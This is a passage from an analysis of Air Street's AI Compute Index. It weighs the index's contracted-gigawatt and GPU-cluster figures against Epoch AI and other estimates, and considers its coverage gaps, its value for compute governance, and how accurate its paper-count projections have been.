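Anthropic's total more than doubled in three months, but most of the increase probably came from older deals. The only deal that clearly dates from after 1 July is Anthropic's agreement with AMD for up to 2 gigawatts, signed on 22 July. The SpaceX lease, which adds 0.3 gigawatts to Anthropic's total, dates from May. OpenAI's whole increase comes from agreements with Cerebras in January and Amazon in February.

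The remaining 5 gigawatts are Anthropic's. The October index lists Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs and up to 5 of Amazon's Trainium chips, while the July index listed only 5 for all non-NVIDIA chips. Anthropic had stated the TPU figure by May. The source list has no date for the Trainium figure and gives that deal only as a number of chips. Air Street Press warned in July that it had not fully charted Anthropic's TPU and Trainium commitments, so the extra 5 gigawatts is more likely a late addition than a new purchase.

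Most of these figures are maximums. Anthropic's agreements with AMD, Amazon and Microsoft are all for "up to" a stated amount. OpenAI's deal with NVIDIA is for "at least" 10 gigawatts, but it is a letter of intent. The source list describes the Broadcom deal as a term sheet.

The chart also omits a good deal of capacity. OpenAI's $250 billion agreement with Microsoft has no gigawatt figure, so it adds nothing. The 300-megawatt figure for the SpaceX lease may be too low, because it covers only what was available at Colossus 1 in the first month. Measured AI puts the full contract at 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites, which would need roughly half a gigawatt.

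The gigawatt figures and GPU counts shouldn't be combined, even after converting one into the other. The same hardware can appear in both. For example, Colossus 1's GPUs are on the Hopper and Grace-Blackwell charts under SpaceXAI, and its power is in Anthropic's contracted total. Much of the contracted capacity will use chips that the GPU charts don't cover, including some that don't exist yet.

The conversion from power to GPU count also depends on the chip. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 uses 340 megawatts for about 230,000 GPUs, or about 676,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Its estimates for Colossus 2 in June give about 465,000 per gigawatt. That is about a third fewer GPUs, but by the same estimates each gigawatt supplies about 45% more computing power because the newer GPUs are faster.

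## Using the index for compute governance and forecasting

Compute governance means that governments can use computing power to observe, allocate or restrict AI development. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips suit this purpose better than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and anyone running thousands of them needs a large building and a lot of electricity. One benefit the paper describes is visibility, meaning a government can tell who is developing advanced AI and with what resources. To do this, it needs to know how much computing power exists, where it is, who owns it and who uses it.

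Public data can give a rough idea of which organisations have the most computing power, but Sastry and colleagues consider it too coarse to rely on alone. They contrast it with the reports that a US executive order of October 2023 required from companies on the location and total computing power of their large clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The paper also cites the Cold War, when exaggerated estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure to expand the American missile programme. A careless reading of the index could produce a similar overestimate. For example, the source list shows the Saudi company HUMAIN with up to 600,000 GB300s, but the first phase is 18,000.

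### Location, ownership and use

The index is weak on location. Many entries in the source list name a city or country, but others, such as CoreWeave's 42,000 H200s, don't, and Air Street publishes no national totals. Even a known location can be hard to interpret. Nscale, a British company, rents its GPUs in Portugal to Microsoft, so the same GPUs could be linked to three countries.

The GPU charts are designed to show ownership, but they omit most of what the largest owners have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. It puts Google's share at about a quarter, but Google has no bar on any of the GPU charts. Microsoft's only Hopper entry is the 14,400-GPU Eagle supercomputer. The research firm Omdia, whose figures Epoch AI uses, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000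 Hopper GPUs in 2024, so the entry is equal to about 3% of the number it bought that year.

The charts show even less about who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so neither has a bar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's at 1.19 million. A regulator who used the owners on the Hopper chart to identify leading AI developers would find Tesla but miss both companies.

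The contracted compute chart does include them, but it mostly shows future capacity. OpenAI reported running 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, whereas the July 2026 chart listed 26 gigawatts for the company, about 14 times as much.

### How much computing power the charts cover

Estimating the index's coverage requires first converting the GPU counts to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases H100-equivalents on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations. Epoch AI's quarterly sales data imply conversion factors of about 0.315 for the A100 and 1 for the H100 and H200. NVIDIA's specifications give roughly 2.3 for a standalone Blackwell GPU and 2.5 for one in a Grace-Blackwell system.

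| Chart | Deployed GPUs, July 2026 | Conversion factor | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 41,208 | 0.315 | 13,000 |
| Hopper | 460,904 | 1 | 461,000 |
| Standalone Blackwell | 20,024 | 2.3 | 46,000 |
| Grace-Blackwell | 100,128 | 2.5 | 250,000 |
| **Total** | **622,264** | | **about 770,000** |

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with NVIDIA supplying over 60%. NVIDIA's share is therefore at least 10.3 million, so the Compute Index's 770,000 would be at most 7.5% of it.

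This overstates the index's coverage, because it compares July's clusters with the previous December's chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of chips tripled during 2025. At the same pace, it would have reached about 30 million by July 2026. If NVIDIA still supplied 60% of it, the index covered about 4% of NVIDIA's capacity and less than 3% of the world's.

The estimate also depends on which GPUs are counted. Epoch AI counts chips once they have been delivered, even if nobody has switched them on. Adding the GPUs that the index labelled as installing in July would double its coverage to almost 9%, although some may not have been delivered yet. Epoch AI's figures are uncertain too, with most of its 90% confidence intervals spanning roughly a factor of two.

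The index's GPU counts can be checked against NVIDIA's sales figures without conversion. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. The July 2026 charts showed about 12% as many deployed Hoppers and 4% as many deployed Blackwells, despite covering nine more months.

By October 2026 the deployed total had risen to at least 2.07 million H100-equivalents, or 8 to 9% of NVIDIA's capacity if that capacity kept growing at its 2025 rate. Colossus 2 made up two-thirds of the total, so the rise in coverage came almost entirely from one disclosure.

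### The largest gaps

The index's most serious omission is custom chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs had a capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about five times the total deployed capacity shown on the index's charts the following July. Google's supplier Broadcom then shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which roughly equals the index's whole deployed total for October.

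Amazon's Trainium chips are also missing from the cluster charts. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, became the world's largest AI data centre in June 2025, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The index mentions Amazon's Trainium project for Anthropic only in its list of agreements. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have also each been the largest, and neither has an entry. Someone using the index to track the largest AI data centres would therefore have missed several.

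The index almost entirely omits China. State of AI Report's Grace-Blackwell chart excludes China-bound and export-restricted parts, according to its notes, and the October source list includes no cluster in mainland China for any chip generation. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That would be about 860,000 H100-equivalents, more than the index's deployed total in July. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the amount they can use is larger.

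Adding NVIDIA clusters in China would only partly fill this gap, because Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as the country's leading source of AI computing power. Information is also harder to get. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) notes that China has refused to declare new supercomputers to lists such as the TOP500, which Air Street uses as a source. Researchers can still study individual sites. For example, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. But the index can't be used to compare the United States and China, or to infer how many Chinese clusters exist from their absence.

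Public machines are much easier to find than private ones. National and academic supercomputers hold 13% of the GPUs in the October Hopper chart, but those GPUs equal only 1.6% of the 4 million Hoppers that NVIDIA had shipped outside China a year earlier. Air Street has probably missed some public machines, but it would have had to miss most of them for their true share to approach 13%. The chart therefore makes the share held by governments and universities look much larger than it is.

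### Which dataset to use instead

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, also collected public information about individual clusters, but used a stricter inclusion rule. A system had to be on one campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. Using automated Google searches, existing lists and manual research, they found 501 such systems from 2019 to early 2025. They estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20% of global AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

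Pilz and colleagues recorded when each system started, so their dataset is better than the index for studying growth. They found that the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, while power needs and hardware costs roughly doubled. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

The index can help test whether such trends have continued. Colossus had 200,000 GPUs in March 2025, the most of any known system. If the leading system had grown 2.5 times a year from there, it would have reached about 790,000 H100-equivalents by September 2026. The index's entry for Colossus 2 is nearly 1.4 million, well above that trend. It is closer to the roughly 1.2 million implied by Epoch AI's more recent finding that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

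Pilz and colleagues place about 75% of the computing power in their dataset in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's figure of about 5% for China is not directly comparable, because it is based on who owns the chips rather than where they are, and it covers a later date. Pilz and colleagues also had little information about TPUs, which probably made their US share too low. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, which uses customs records, is a newer source for national shares. The OECD has developed a method for measuring the AI computing power that public cloud companies offer in each country. The method would suit a government that wants to know what its researchers and businesses can rent locally.

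Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips without having to find each cluster. For NVIDIA's chips, it divides the company's revenue by estimated prices to get the number sold. It then uses NVIDIA's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending to split the chips among owners. Because the estimates include secret fleets, they are the best source on how much computing power exists and who owns it.

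The method has its own errors. Epoch AI's model estimated 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025, about 15% below Huang's figure, and dividing the chips among owners adds uncertainty. The method also can't show which building a chip is in. Epoch AI covers location in a separate dataset of data centres, which by September 2026 included an estimated 44% of global AI computing power across 86 sites.

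The estimates of who uses the chips are even less certain. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, mainly because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. These estimates are still much more useful than the index for identifying who could train the largest models.

The index is most useful for looking up a particular NVIDIA cluster, especially a smaller one. Estimates of the largest owners may leave out a country with a 1,500-GPU national cluster, but the index lists the cluster's chip type, number of GPUs and usually a source.

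### Use in policy research

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation that advises governments, may have used the index in its study of 55 countries, *State of Compute Access* (2023). The study refers to "tracking A100 clusters and AI chip usage in research at an aggregate global level", which closely matches the two halves of the index at the time. However, none of its 23 footnotes cites the index, and the institute commissioned its country data from Omdia. The institute also published a separate methodology annex, which is worth checking before citing the study as a policy use of the index.

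If the institute did use the index, it was for global background, which suits the data better than ranking countries does. The institute's recommendations, such as regional sharing of computing power and more stable electricity grids, depend on national conditions that the index doesn't measure.

### How accurate the projections were

Air Street's projections for 2025 are the easiest to check, because its mid-2026 post gives growth rates relative to the final 2025 counts. Readers can calculate each 2025 count from the 2026 figure and its growth rate. For AMD, Air Street Press published the 2025 count directly.

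| Chips | Projected in June 2025 | Final 2025 count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracked chips | 43,300 | 44,570 (49,339 ÷ 1.107) | 2.8% too low |
| NVIDIA | 38,735 | 40,320 (44,715 ÷ 1.109) | 3.9% too low |
| AMD | just under 528 (264 × 2) | 251 | about twice too high |

Air Street's projections for the total and for NVIDIA were good. It correctly expected both to fall in 2025, and assuming no change from 2024 would have produced errors of about 10%.

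The projection for AMD was clearly wrong. Air Street Press wrote that AMD was "growing nearly 100%", but its paper count fell by 5%. If AMD papers were on course to reach about 520 for the year, roughly 200 should already have appeared by 1 June, and a final count of 251 would leave only about 50 for the remaining seven months. Such a sudden drop is very unlikely, so Air Street's unexplained normalisation of the final 2025 counts may have lowered the figure. It could also have affected the apparent accuracy of the other projections.

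The startup projection was probably also too high. Air Street expected 695 papers in 2025. Its later growth rates imply about 177 for Groq and 224 for Cerebras, and it says SambaNova and Cambricon had fewer than the 85 papers projected for them in 2026. Graphcore and Habana together would have needed more than 200 for the total to reach 695, but Air Street had already reported that Graphcore's count was collapsing.

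In 2026 Air Street again projected that AMD's paper count would nearly double, from 251 to 472. It may well do so this time, but the earlier result is a good reason to wait for the final count. Based on one year of evidence, the projections seem reliable to within a few percent for large categories and much less reliable for chips with a few hundred papers.

### Whether papers predict industry use

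In June 2025, Air Street Press called chip use in research papers "a leading indicator of industry usage", arguing that researchers are early adopters. If so, a chip should become common in papers before companies install it in large numbers.

For NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, papers by contrast followed industry use by a year or two. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA shipped about 890,000 H100s in 2023, but Zeta Alpha found only 160 papers that named the chip that year. Shipments of the H100 and H200 climbed to about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024 alone, and by the first half of 2025 Hopper had fallen to 15 to 20% of NVIDIA's AI chip revenue. The paper count for the two chips was only about 4,650 in 2025, and Air Street projects that it will more than double in 2026. Air Street attributes this growth to the 2024 and 2025 build-out reaching published research.

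Paper counts would not have predicted the growth in TPU shipments or AMD's largest deal. Air Street projected that TPU mentions would fall 7% in 2026, the year Broadcom's quarterly TPU shipments, measured in computing power, reached about seven times their late-2024 level. Papers mentioning AMD chips were declining slightly in 2025, when OpenAI agreed to use 6 gigawatts of them.

The startup rankings have a mixed record as a forecast. Graphcore lost its 2022 lead within a year and was sold to SoftBank in 2024. Cerebras, which overtook it, signed its agreement with OpenAI in January 2026. That is the best evidence for the rankings' predictive value, but it is weak because most of the papers come from the startups themselves.

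Groq isn't evidence for the argument, because it was behind Cerebras in 2025 and ranks first only in the 2026 projection, after its deal with NVIDIA. Air Street Press calls that deal an acquisition, but Groq announced it in December 2025 as a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Groq said its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff would join NVIDIA, and that Groq would continue as an independent company.

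In 2026, Air Street narrowed its claim. It now holds that citations can run ahead of certain kinds of adoption, but that they reveal little about the chips closed laboratories use or the chips behind APIs. This answers the TPU objection, since most TPU use is of that kind, but it answers the H100 objection only if the claim is limited to smaller companies that adopt chips after the large cloud providers. Air Street hasn't specified which forms of adoption it means or how far citations should lead adoption, so the narrower claim can't yet be tested.

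The lag may help forecast which chips researchers will have access to. Blackwell appeared in about 200 papers in 2025, its first full year on sale, similar to the H100's 160 in 2023. Air Street projects 902 papers for 2026. If Blackwell follows Hopper's path, its count should keep rising steeply through 2027 and 2028, even if companies have switched to NVIDIA's next generation by then.
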